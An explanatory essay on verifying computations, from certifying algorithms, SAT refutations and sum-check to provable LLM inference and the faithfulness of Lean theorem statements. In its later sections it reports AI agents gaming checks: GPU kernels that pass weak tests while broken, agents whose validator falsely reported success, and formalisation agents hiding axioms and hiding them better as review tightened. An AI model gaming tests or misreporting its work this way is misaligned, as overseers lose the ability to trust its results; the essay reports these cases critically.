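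Later versions of the program return a witness either way. The witness is a layout if the graph is planar, and otherwise a part of the graph that has one of two forbidden shapes, possibly with extra points along the lines. One shape is five points, each joined to all the others. Kuratowski's theorem, which is hard to prove, shows that every non-planar graph contains one of the two shapes. The user needs only the easy fact that neither shape can be drawn without crossings, not the theorem.

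For the five-point shape, this follows from Euler's formula, points + regions = lines + 2, which holds for any connected drawing without crossings. The shape has 5 points and 10 lines, so such a drawing would have 7 regions. But each region has at least three lines around it and each line borders at most two regions, so there can be at most 20/3 regions, which rounds down to 6.

The planarity program has about 900 lines of code, and its checkers have 130. For another LEDA program, which pairs up as many points of a graph as possible, the figures are 280 and 26. A witness also makes testing easier, because programmers can test a certifying program on any input, including those whose answer nobody knows. An accepted witness shows only that one answer is right, so the program may still fail on other inputs.

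*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studies programs that return no witness. Its checker runs the program on other inputs and tests whether the answers are consistent with each other. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if the answer being checked is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

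Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended this approach to correcting errors. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but always gets 17 + 25 wrong. The user can still get the right answer by picking a random number, say 40, and having the program compute 17 + 40 = 57, 25 − 40 = −15 and 57 + (−15) = 42. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow checkers to be complicated programs but assume the checkers have no bugs.

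### Proving that nothing satisfies a formula

For some questions, one answer is easier to certify than the other. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. If it finds some, those values are the witness, and the checker substitutes them into the formula. If the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, there are no values to substitute. Engineers often care most about this second answer, because they write formulas whose solutions would be bugs or possible attacks and hope that there are none.

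The certificate for an unsatisfiable formula is a refutation, a derivation that ends in a contradiction. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) gives an example with two variables and four clauses, where a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Steps 5 and 6 of the example are the refutation.

| Number | Clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
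| 3 | not x or y | given |
| 4 | not x or not y | given |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

To check step 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no true alternative. So x must be true, and the checker adds clause 5 to the list. At step 6, clause 5 makes x true and clause 3 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. The original four clauses therefore contradict one another.

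Solvers write such refutations in standard formats. A DRAT file lists only the new clauses, here x and the empty clause, and the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify each one. An LRAT file includes the hints, in the order in which the checker should use them. With x as variable 1 and y as variable 2, the whole LRAT refutation is two lines of numbers, in which each 0 ends a list:

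```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

LRAT checkers can be small because they do no searching, but refutations can be enormous. In 1985 Armin Haken proved this for resolution, a system whose only rule combines two clauses such as "x or A" and "not x or B" into "A or B". He used formulas which assert that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. These formulas are obviously unsatisfiable, but their shortest resolution refutations grow exponentially with n.

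DRAT and LRAT also allow a stronger kind of step, which can add a clause that does not follow from the earlier ones, provided that adding it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The pigeon formulas have refutations of polynomial length that use such steps. But no proof system is likely to have short refutations for every unsatisfiable formula. If one did, every problem in NP would have short, easily checked certificates for its no answers as well as its yes answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

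Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek produced a famous example of the imbalance in 2016. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. For n = 7,824 the witness is such a colouring, which takes one bit per number and so fits in less than a kilobyte, and the checker examines about 9,500 triples. For n = 7,825 no colouring works, and the DRAT refutation took up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times the size of the colouring. They published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anybody with enough computing power can rebuild the full refutation.

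### AI agents build the checkers

All this depends on the checker being correct. LEDA's developers thought checkers were so short that any programmer should get them right. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that one of its authors used to say the same, and proposes formally verifying the checkers instead.

Philipp's results support the more cautious view. A widely used LRAT checker accepted an empty clause with no hints as a refutation of the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂", although both are true whenever x₂ is true. A DRAT checker read −010 as −8, because a leading zero marks a base-eight number in some programming languages, and so found a contradiction where there was none. Philipp found faults this serious in three proof checkers and five solvers.

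AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote Philipp's own checkers, and the project trusts the agents no more than it trusts the solvers. A human decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the agents' code or proofs. For each certificate format, the agents first use the proof assistant Isabelle to write a specification, a checker, and a proof that whatever the checker accepts is true. For most formats, they also write a second, faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. Software stops the agents from editing a specification once reviewers have approved it, and every result comes with a list of what the user must still trust.

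Verus relies on the solver z3, one of the programs that the project set out not to trust. The agents therefore modified z3 to produce certificates, and ran their checkers on every answer that z3 gave while Verus was verifying those checkers. This would be circular with the Rust checkers alone, but one of the checkers from Isabelle, which do not depend on Verus or z3, must also accept each certificate.

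A human has to read only a small part of the code. For LRAT, the specification consists of 26 lines of Isabelle and a 276-line restatement for Verus, while the Rust checker has 7,677 lines.

The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, including the three that make up the Rust checkers. They also accepted all 206 SAT refutations in the test set, the largest of which was 4.6 gigabytes. Of 15,693 runs of clingo, a solver for problems written as logical rules, 15,662 produced proofs that both checkers accepted. The verified LRAT checker was as fast as the fastest unverified one on a single thread. Confirming z3's answers took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus had originally needed. However, all 20 packages came from Philipp's own projects, and the certificate format covers only what they needed, so the perfect score on z3's answers is weak evidence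 of how well the format would handle other people's code.

Philipp also tried to get false claims through. The LRAT checkers rejected all five bogus refutations, but the ordinary software that checked the agents let faults through in six places, which the agents then fixed. The agents' own tests were unreliable throughout. One specification, covering part of Verus's translation into z3's language, failed four of six independent reviews, although the agents' validator had reported complete success each time.

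Even a verified checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong problem. Philipp gave the solver Sundance a script that assumes x = 1, withdraws that assumption, and then assumes x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, reported a contradiction and supplied a correct refutation of "x = 1 and x = 2", which the verified LRAT checker accepted. To prevent this, the checker should read the original problem itself. McConnell and colleagues give a simpler example of the same mistake, in which someone checks that a sorting program's output is in order but not that it contains the same items as the input.

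Philipp acknowledges that the LRAT specification requires soundness but not completeness. A checker could meet it and still wrongly reject some valid refutations, or do something unwanted in addition to checking. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks test whether the checker accepts valid refutations. The proof gives no assurance about behaviour that the specification omits, and Philipp concludes that only a careful review of the specification can find such omissions.

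### Passing a test is weaker evidence

Programmers more often test a program than have it produce witnesses. They run it on some inputs and compare its outputs with known answers. No theorem connects passing such a test with being correct on other inputs, and programs written by AI show how much this can matter.

A GPU kernel, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is a small program that carries out one numerical operation on a graphics processor. Developers now use language models to write faster versions of existing kernels. The usual test runs the new version on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the outputs are close to those of a trusted reference program. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) found that an output of all zeros passes this test on 4 of 60 problems from the benchmark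 KernelBench. One of their own AI-written kernels had passed with a 283-fold speedup even though it filled in only 0.3 percent of its output.

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (August 2026), Shah and Shrestha audited 2,638 machine-written kernels from a public collection. The system that produced them had recorded a speedup for each, which Shah and Shrestha took as a sign that it had accepted the kernel as correct. Their ten stricter tests included changing the input size, repeating the same run, and inserting infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the value that marks an invalid result such as 0/0). They found 1,043 kernels (39.5 percent) broken in ways that no allowance for rounding error could excuse. KernelBench's standard test accepted 2,472 kernels, including 1,487 that failed at least one of the stricter tests. Only 14 kernels failed the standard test and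 passed the stricter ones.

The 39.5 percent depends heavily on one test. Of the 1,043 broken kernels, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returned an infinity or a NaN, and without that test the figure falls to 8.7 percent. Shah and Shrestha count this as a fault because each kernel is meant to be a drop-in replacement for the reference, and because a NaN that disappears can hide an error elsewhere. A programmer who never expects inputs that produce these values might disagree. Even without the test, 229 kernels would still count as broken, for faults such as giving different results on repeated runs or failing to run at all.

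Better tests catch many of these problems. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes 453 kernels that were still faster than the reference after passing a stronger set of hidden tests. Two AI judges agreed on flagging only six of them, and four of those were genuine cheats. But even stricter tests cover only some inputs, so the roughly 1,000 kernels that passed all of Shah and Shrestha's tests may still fail on an input nobody has tried.

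## Checking a long computation with a few random questions

A few random questions can be enough to confirm one run of a program, even if the run was far too long for the observer to repeat. The observer has to accept a small chance of believing a wrong answer, but can calculate that chance in advance. Testing a program on a few inputs, by contrast, gives little evidence of how it behaves on others.

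Suppose a prover multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns the product C. The usual method takes a billion multiplications. If one of the million entries of C is wrong, an observer who recomputes 1,000 random entries has a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish mention a much better check, due to Rūsiņš Freivalds. The observer picks a column r of 1,000 random numbers and tests whether A(Br) = Cr. This means multiplying a matrix by a column three times, which takes three million multiplications.

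To see why the check works, let all the numbers be integers modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. If the entry of C in row i and column j is wrong by e, this adds e · rⱼ to row i of Cr. For any choice of the other numbers in r, only one of the p possible values of rⱼ makes row i match. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/p, even if only one entry is wrong.

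### The sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check works only for matrix multiplication. The sum-check protocol is the basis of methods for checking much more general computations. It confirms the sum of a polynomial's values over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. *State of the Art Report* (2023) traces the protocol to Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

Take g(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its values at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 3, 3, 4 and 6, which add up to 16. The prover claims this sum, and the exchange goes as follows.

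1. The prover sends the line 4X + 6, which should equal g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The checker adds the line's values at 0 and 1 and gets 6 + 10 = 16, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number, 5, and sends it to the prover. The line gives 4 · 5 + 6 = 26 there, so the prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 26.
3. The prover sends 10Y + 8, which should equal g(5, Y). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8 + 18 = 26.
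4. The checker picks another random number, 7, where this line gives 78. It then calculates g(5, 7) = 70 + 5 + 3 = 78 itself, and accepts.

This check takes more work than adding up four terms, but a sum over 50 variables would have 2⁵⁰ terms, about a quadrillion. If g still had degree one in each variable, the checker would receive 50 lines, each described by two numbers, and evaluate g once.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 20. It can't send the true line, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 16, so it sends another, say 6X + 7, whose values are 7 and 13. Two different lines agree in at most one place, and these agree at X = 48, where both give 4. If the checker happens to pick 48, the prover's remaining claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. If the checker picks X = 5, the false line gives 37 when the true value is 26, so the prover must defend another false claim.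 It might send 11Y + 13, which agrees with the true line 10Y + 8 only at Y = 92. If the checker then picks Y = 7, the false line gives 90, but the checker calculates 78 and rejects the claim.

In each round, a false claim thus has at most a 1/97 chance of turning into a true one, so over two rounds the chance is at most 2/97, or about 2.1 percent. An honest prover always passes. The general bound in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) is the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the size of the field (the set of numbers in use, here the 97 remainders). Here that bound is 4/97, because there are two variables and the term 2xy has degree two. The 2/97 bound is tighter because the checker accepts only lines as messages.

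The checker must enforce this restriction. Without it, the prover could support its false claim of 20 by sending 4X + 6 + 4(1 − X⁹⁶). This polynomial equals 10 at both 0 and 1, so the two values add up to 20 as claimed. Modulo 97, X⁹⁶ equals 1 for every X except 0, so the polynomial also agrees with the true line, 4X + 6, at 96 of the 97 possible challenges.

The prover must also send each message before it learns the next challenge. If it had known that the checker would pick 5, it could have sent 79X + 19. This line's values at 0 and 1 add up to 20 modulo 97, and at 5 it gives 26, the true value.

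A larger prime can make the error bound as small as desired. With 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 97, the bound falls to 2/(2⁶¹ − 1), less than one in 10¹⁸, and the checker does the same number of operations on somewhat longer numbers. Polynomials with many variables need a larger prime, since 50 rounds modulo 97 would give a useless bound of 50/97. If the observer wants the ordinary sum, the prime must also be larger than any value the sum could take, because a claim of 16 is the same as a claim of 113 modulo 97.

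### What an unlimited prover can show

Sum-check applies to logical formulas once they are rewritten as polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The sum of the polynomial over all settings of the variables is the number of settings that satisfy the formula. If the formula is unsatisfiable, this sum is 0, and a prover can use sum-check to show it. Unsatisfiable formulas probably have no short certificates in general, but they do have short interactive proofs if the observer accepts a tiny chance of error.

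This method requires a lot of work from the prover. For the problem of colouring the numbers up to 7,825, whose refutation filled 200 terabytes, the exchange would have at most 7,825 rounds. But a prover using the obvious method would have to add up as many as 2⁷⁸²⁵ terms, too many for any computer.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include deciding who wins many board games under perfect play. Interactive proofs with a polynomial-time checker can't cover problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange, one at a time, and calculate the best chance any prover has of convincing the checker. The class of problems with such proofs, called IP, is therefore exactly PSPACE. This result later inspired proposals for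 AI debate, in which two systems argue before a weaker judge.

The theorem assumes only that the challenges are random and that the prover cannot predict them, so it holds even if the prover is dishonest or has unlimited computing power. It gives no bound on how long an honest prover will take.

### Delegating an ordinary computation

Somebody who rents a server wants proving the result to take the server little more work than computing it. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), first presented in 2008, describes an interactive proof for this case. The prover needs only polynomial time, which is why the subtitle calls the proofs "for muggles", the Harry Potter word for people without magic. The checker runs in time nearly proportional to the length of the input.

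The method treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple gates arranged in layers, in which each gate takes its inputs from the layer below. A polynomial encodes the values in each layer, and each value of that polynomial is a sum over gates in the layer below. The prover starts with a claim about the output. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the value of the next layer's polynomial at a random point. Repeating this layer by layer leaves only a claim about the input, which the checker has and can test the claim against.

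Jin (2024) states the theorem for circuits with S gates and d layers. The prover's running time is polynomial in S, while the checker's grows with the input length plus d, apart from logarithmic factors. For a circuit with a trillion gates, 1,000 layers and a million inputs, the checker therefore takes closer to a million steps than a trillion, although the logarithmic factors can be large.

The protocol needs no cryptography, but the circuit must be regular, meaning that a short program can describe its wiring. Otherwise the checker would have to read the whole circuit to determine what the prover was supposed to compute. The circuit must also be shallow. If every step depends on the one before, there are about as many layers as steps, and checking the result takes no less work than repeating the computation.

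### Reading three bits of a proof

An observer could instead ask for the full record of a computation and check only a few places in it. With an ordinary record, this would probably miss a single wrong step. A *probabilistically checkable proof* is a record that the prover has rewritten so that any mistake shows up in many places.

A simple way to spread out information is to list parities. For the three-bit record 101, the prover takes each of the eight subsets of positions and writes down whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s. If the last bit flips, changing the record to 100, the parity changes for every subset that includes the last position, which is half of them. A one-bit change flips half the parities in a record of any length, so one random entry reveals the difference half the time. Further tests check that the list is a list of parities and that the record it encodes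 obeys the rules of the computation.

This list has 2ⁿ entries for n bits, but much shorter encodings exist. Walfish and Blumberg explain in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that, by the PCP theorem and its later refinements, a checker needs to read only three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. One reading can miss a false claim, so the checker takes several. In a prototype that Setty and colleagues built on related ideas, a single run missed a wrong answer with probability up to 7/8, and 80 runs reduced this to below 3 in 100,000.

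The prover must compute and write out the encoded proof. The checker must be able to read any position in it, and the prover must not change it after learning which positions the checker will read. This method was impractical for a long time. Walfish and Blumberg note that the early constructions would have needed thousands of years to generate and check a proof, and more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe.

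### Arguments that rely on cryptography

Joe Kilian found a way to leave the encoded proof with the prover, which first commits to it with a hash function, a program that turns any data into a short fingerprint. The prover hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the checker. To reveal an entry later, the prover sends it with the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which means 30 fingerprints for about a billion entries. The checker uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and checks that it matches the one sent earlier. To change an entry after committing, the prover would have to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

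Computer scientists call this an *argument*, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find two inputs with the same hash and cheat. It is *succinct* if the evidence is much shorter than the computation. The prover still has to run the computation, encode the record and hash it. The checker tests a few entries and fingerprints, and must assume that nobody can break the hash function.

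The exchange can also shrink to a single message. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed that the prover calculate each challenge by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover then cannot choose a message to suit the challenge, because changing the message changes the challenge. Anyone can check the result later without contacting the prover. The security argument assumes that the hash function's outputs behave like random numbers. A prover can still retry in private until a false proof passes. At an error probability of 2/97, about 50 attempts would be enough, so these systems aim for probabilities such as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

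### The price of proving a neural network's answer

In 2015 Walfish and Blumberg still called the existing systems "basically toys". Provers typically had to do thousands of times as much work as the original computation, or more, although the factor was between 10 and 100 for a few well-structured problems. Every system they measured took longer to check a product of 128 × 128 matrices than ordinary code took to compute it.

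Language models have since become a main application of these proofs. A user of an AI service receives only text and can't tell whether it came from the advertised model or a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives this problem as a reason for its system FlashProve. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and then proves that a response came from a model with those weights. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which suits sum-check well because every entry of a product is a sum.

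*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another such system and compares it with earlier ones, including zkLLM and Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT*.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | not stated | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s |
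| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |

The systems prove different things, so the times are only roughly comparable. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token of the reply, while a Sable proof covers every token and the decision to stop. Unlike Sable's, FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as performing it with Sable's own software, and about 90 times as long as performing it with a standard fast engine. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time a standard engine takes to process the prompt. At public rental prices, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

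Checking the proof took longer than the original computation. Sable's software performed the original run in 1.86 seconds on a GPU, while checking took 18.8 seconds on one CPU core. Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to need a few seconds. The observer also has to download 134.8 MiB of evidence, but needs neither a GPU nor the model's weights. Checking time grows more slowly than the sequence length. For a sequence four times as long, proving took 4.3 times as long and checking 2.1 times.

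Provers of this kind also change the program. Computers normally run neural networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the order of additions matters. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and specifies exactly how each value is rounded. It also proves that every value stays small enough not to wrap around the prime, as 113 does modulo 97. The integer version is slightly worse, scoring 81.8 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.2 for the original model. Its most likely next token matches the original's in 86.3 percent of positions. A provider that uses Sable has to serve this version to its customers.

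Proving training is much further from being practical. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving the covered operations for a 512-token piece of training took 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a trillion-token training run would take one such machine about 8,000 years.

Song reduces the work of proving by proving only randomly chosen blocks of the computation. If at least half of the work is wrong, each random block has at least a one-half chance of exposing it. Song assumes that a cheating provider may make 2⁶⁴ attempts and aims to keep the provider's overall chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires about 64 + 40 = 104 blocks. The actual design uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in total. A provider may still pass with just under half of the work wrong in every response. Lowering that threshold to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 blocks.

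### When it is better to run the computation again

The older way to check a remote computer is to give another one the same job. Setty and colleagues describe volunteer computing, where about 30 projects used the BOINC platform to run scientific calculations on volunteers' idle home computers, and some volunteers returned wrong answers. A project can send each job to several volunteers and compare the results. If each volunteer is independently wrong 1 percent of the time, two will both be wrong on only one job in 10,000.

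Comparing results from several machines is reliable only if the machines fail independently. Walfish and Blumberg point out that cloud providers tend to run identical hardware and software, so their machines can all make the same mistake. Volunteers can also collude. A succinct argument doesn't depend on independent failures, and it works even against a prover that controls every machine.

If two provers disagree, the observer can find out which is right without repeating the whole computation. The observer asks both for their state halfway through. If the states match, the disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The observer then repeats the question on that half. For a trillion steps, about 40 questions narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the observer can run alone. This method, called refereed delegation, needs at least one honest prover. It also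 needs a computation that gives exactly the same result each time, and floating-point software often doesn't. Observers can allow small differences, but then a dishonest prover can make small changes undetected.

Current proposals for verifying AI workloads mostly rely on rerunning samples. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that a developer commit to records of what its machines did, and that an inspector later demand a random sample of those records. A secure facility that both sides can monitor then reruns the sampled work and checks the results against the commitments. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, the plan would switch to them, since they also hide the data. The agenda of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, included both approaches as well as trusted hardware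 and physical sensors.

Sampling suits this purpose because an illicit training run uses a lot of computing time, which gives a spot check many pieces to find. If a developer has misreported 1 percent of its work, an inspector who reruns 300 random pieces has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

Rerunning also takes far less computation at present. Three full runs take three times as much as the original, while a Sable proof takes at least 41 times as much. An observer who has a suitable machine, is allowed to see the weights and inputs, and can get exactly repeatable results should rerun the program. A proof makes more sense when an observer doesn't meet one of these conditions, or when many people want to check the same result. Fifty observers rerunning a computation use about as much GPU time as one Sable proof, and any number of people can check that proof without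 a GPU.

### A correct run can produce a wrong answer

All these methods show that a particular program produced a particular output from a given input. Suppose a language model is asked whether 8053 is prime and replies that it equals 83 × 97. A provider could prove that the model gave this reply, and every checker should accept the proof, but the reply is false because 83 × 97 is 8051. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what external tools report to a model and the model's own decision to cut its reasoning short.

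The usefulness of a proof that a program ran correctly depends on what one knows about the program. If the program is a language model, the proof shows that the model gave a certain answer, but few people would infer from this alone that the answer is true. If the program is a sound proof checker and it outputs "accept", a proof that it ran correctly also shows that the statement it was given has a derivation.

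## Whether the proved statement is the intended one

On the blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition compiles, but the statement is false. The real theorem is about positive integers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This slip is fairly harmless, since a sound checker will never accept a proof of a false statement. A slip that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the definition required positive numbers but also restricted n to multiples of 4. That statement is true and follows from Fermat's own proof for the exponent 4. A prover could send a valid proof of it under the name FermatsLastTheorem, and every checker would accept it.

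In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) distinguish the claim an author makes in words, the artefact a tool checks, and the verdict the tool returns. A proof assistant gives a reliable verdict on its artefact, the formal statement. It doesn't check the claim in words, so somebody has to compare that claim with the formal statement.

### Too weak, too strong or about something else

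*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) illustrates the possible mistakes with a school inequality, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all real a, b ≥ 0.

| Condition in Lean | Result |
|---|---|
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | the intended statement |
| a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 | true but weaker, since it leaves out cases such as a = ½ |
| a + b ≥ 0 | true in Lean, but partly by convention |

For a = 10 and b = −1, the product is −10, which has no real square root. Lean's square root function must return a value for every real number, and for negative numbers it returns 0. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 4.5, which is true but doesn't involve a square root in the usual mathematical sense.

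Such conventions can also hide that an object does not exist. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines n as the least natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So in Lean, n = 0 and r = 1/(n + 1) = 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. A reader who saw only the theorem would assume that r was well defined.

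### Reading the definitions underneath

The meaning of a statement depends on every definition it uses, directly or indirectly, and checking them all can take a long time. In one of Buzzard's examples, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, which lacks some of the necessary concepts.

The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, the AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of most of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully.

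The reader must check the statement and the definitions it unfolds to, but can skip the other lines because they don't affect what the statement means. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that even a bizarre lemma inside a proof does no harm once the kernel has accepted the whole proof.

In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results, with the statements in separate files. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured 20.6 MB of proofs and only 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files contained 218 definitions. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, included its own definitions of Turing machines and NP. A reader has to compare each of these definitions with the standard one.

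Sometimes the mismatch is much cruder, and the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that around 38 of 290 results that came with code had this problem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

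OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formalisations were complete. Still, anyone who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every result that came with Lean code would have been wrong about 13 percent of the time.

Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors. Bastounis and colleagues also found an estimate in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations that uses four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, so these mismatches matter only to a reader who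 wants to trust the written argument as well as the theorem.

### Too few readers

Kallel and El Louadi argue that easy proof checking makes human judgement the scarce resource. Comparing a formal statement with an open question takes an expert in the subject who can also read Lean, and the number of such experts doesn't grow when AI systems produce more proofs. Referees who read a proof line by line would also notice if the statement made no sense, and machine checking removes that safeguard. In its own records, OpenAI lists the August results as reviewed by agents.

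They also argue that no machine can ever take over this comparison. To compare an informal question with a formal statement, a machine would first need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to judge whether that version was right. The argument shows that some human judgement is necessary, but not how much. If a statement uses only familiar definitions, the judgement may take only a few minutes.

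Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every definition like "the least n such that ...", whether any such n exists. Eigner and colleagues conclude from this that a human has to stay involved, but humans have no general method for such questions either. A better reason to involve a human is that the author has to settle some ambiguities, such as whether "natural numbers" includes 0.

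Kallel and El Louadi's main example is a dispute over OpenAI's counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, a problem about infinite groups. A critic claimed that the groups in the counterexample lack a required property, and the dispute was still unresolved in late August. But by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, the formal statement includes this property in its standard form. If so, the kernel has already verified that the groups have it, barring a bug, and readers need only examine the other definitions. The dispute may be due less to a shortage of experts than to people not knowing what a checked proof had already ruled out.

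Experts also make mistakes when formalising statements. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems of 50 papers by hand, and reviewed each one. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, gives an upper bound containing log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2. If ℓ = 1, the bound is 0, but the quantity it should bound is positive.

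The team checked the AI's findings and fixed the statements before release. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of 3,604 statements, had needed 511 such fixes by October 2026.

### Twenty-six textbooks

A project at Meta left nearly all the reading to AI. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, used thousands of AI agents to translate 26 textbooks into over 45,000 Lean declarations. They counted 2,855 of 4,007 target statements (71.3 percent) as formalised. A statement counted only if each of three AI judges, who rated its faithfulness, proof and code, gave it at least 3 points out of 5.

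The agents often cheated. They hid axioms deep in the code, and they sometimes replaced a complicated object, such as a manifold, with a much simpler one, which could spoil every statement that depended on it. When reviewers became stricter, the agents hid the axioms better.

Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results. Jack McCarthy could not find a single accurate statement in a book for which the project had reported a score of 56 percent. Only *Geometry of Manifolds* has that score in the project's results, so a bad definition of a manifold may be the cause. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry code and found that it had proved what was already in Mathlib and "failed on everything else". Eigner and colleagues repeat this criticism from Bastounis and colleagues but did not examine the code themselves.

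Rammal and colleagues asked mathematicians with Lean experience to review one book, on algebraic combinatorics. The reviewers approved most of it but found that the hardest statements were not faithful, and that two of them relied on added axioms. Rammal and colleagues took this as support for their AI judges. But the book had the third-highest score of the 26, so the review is weak evidence about the books the agents had more trouble with. In June slides about the project, Meta (2026) listed working with Lean experts on faithfulness as a next step.

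### Definitions that people have already checked

The simplest remedy is to write statements with Mathlib's definitions, which many people have read and used. Problems for Lean's public leaderboard of AI-written proofs are supposed to need perhaps a page of definitions beyond Mathlib.

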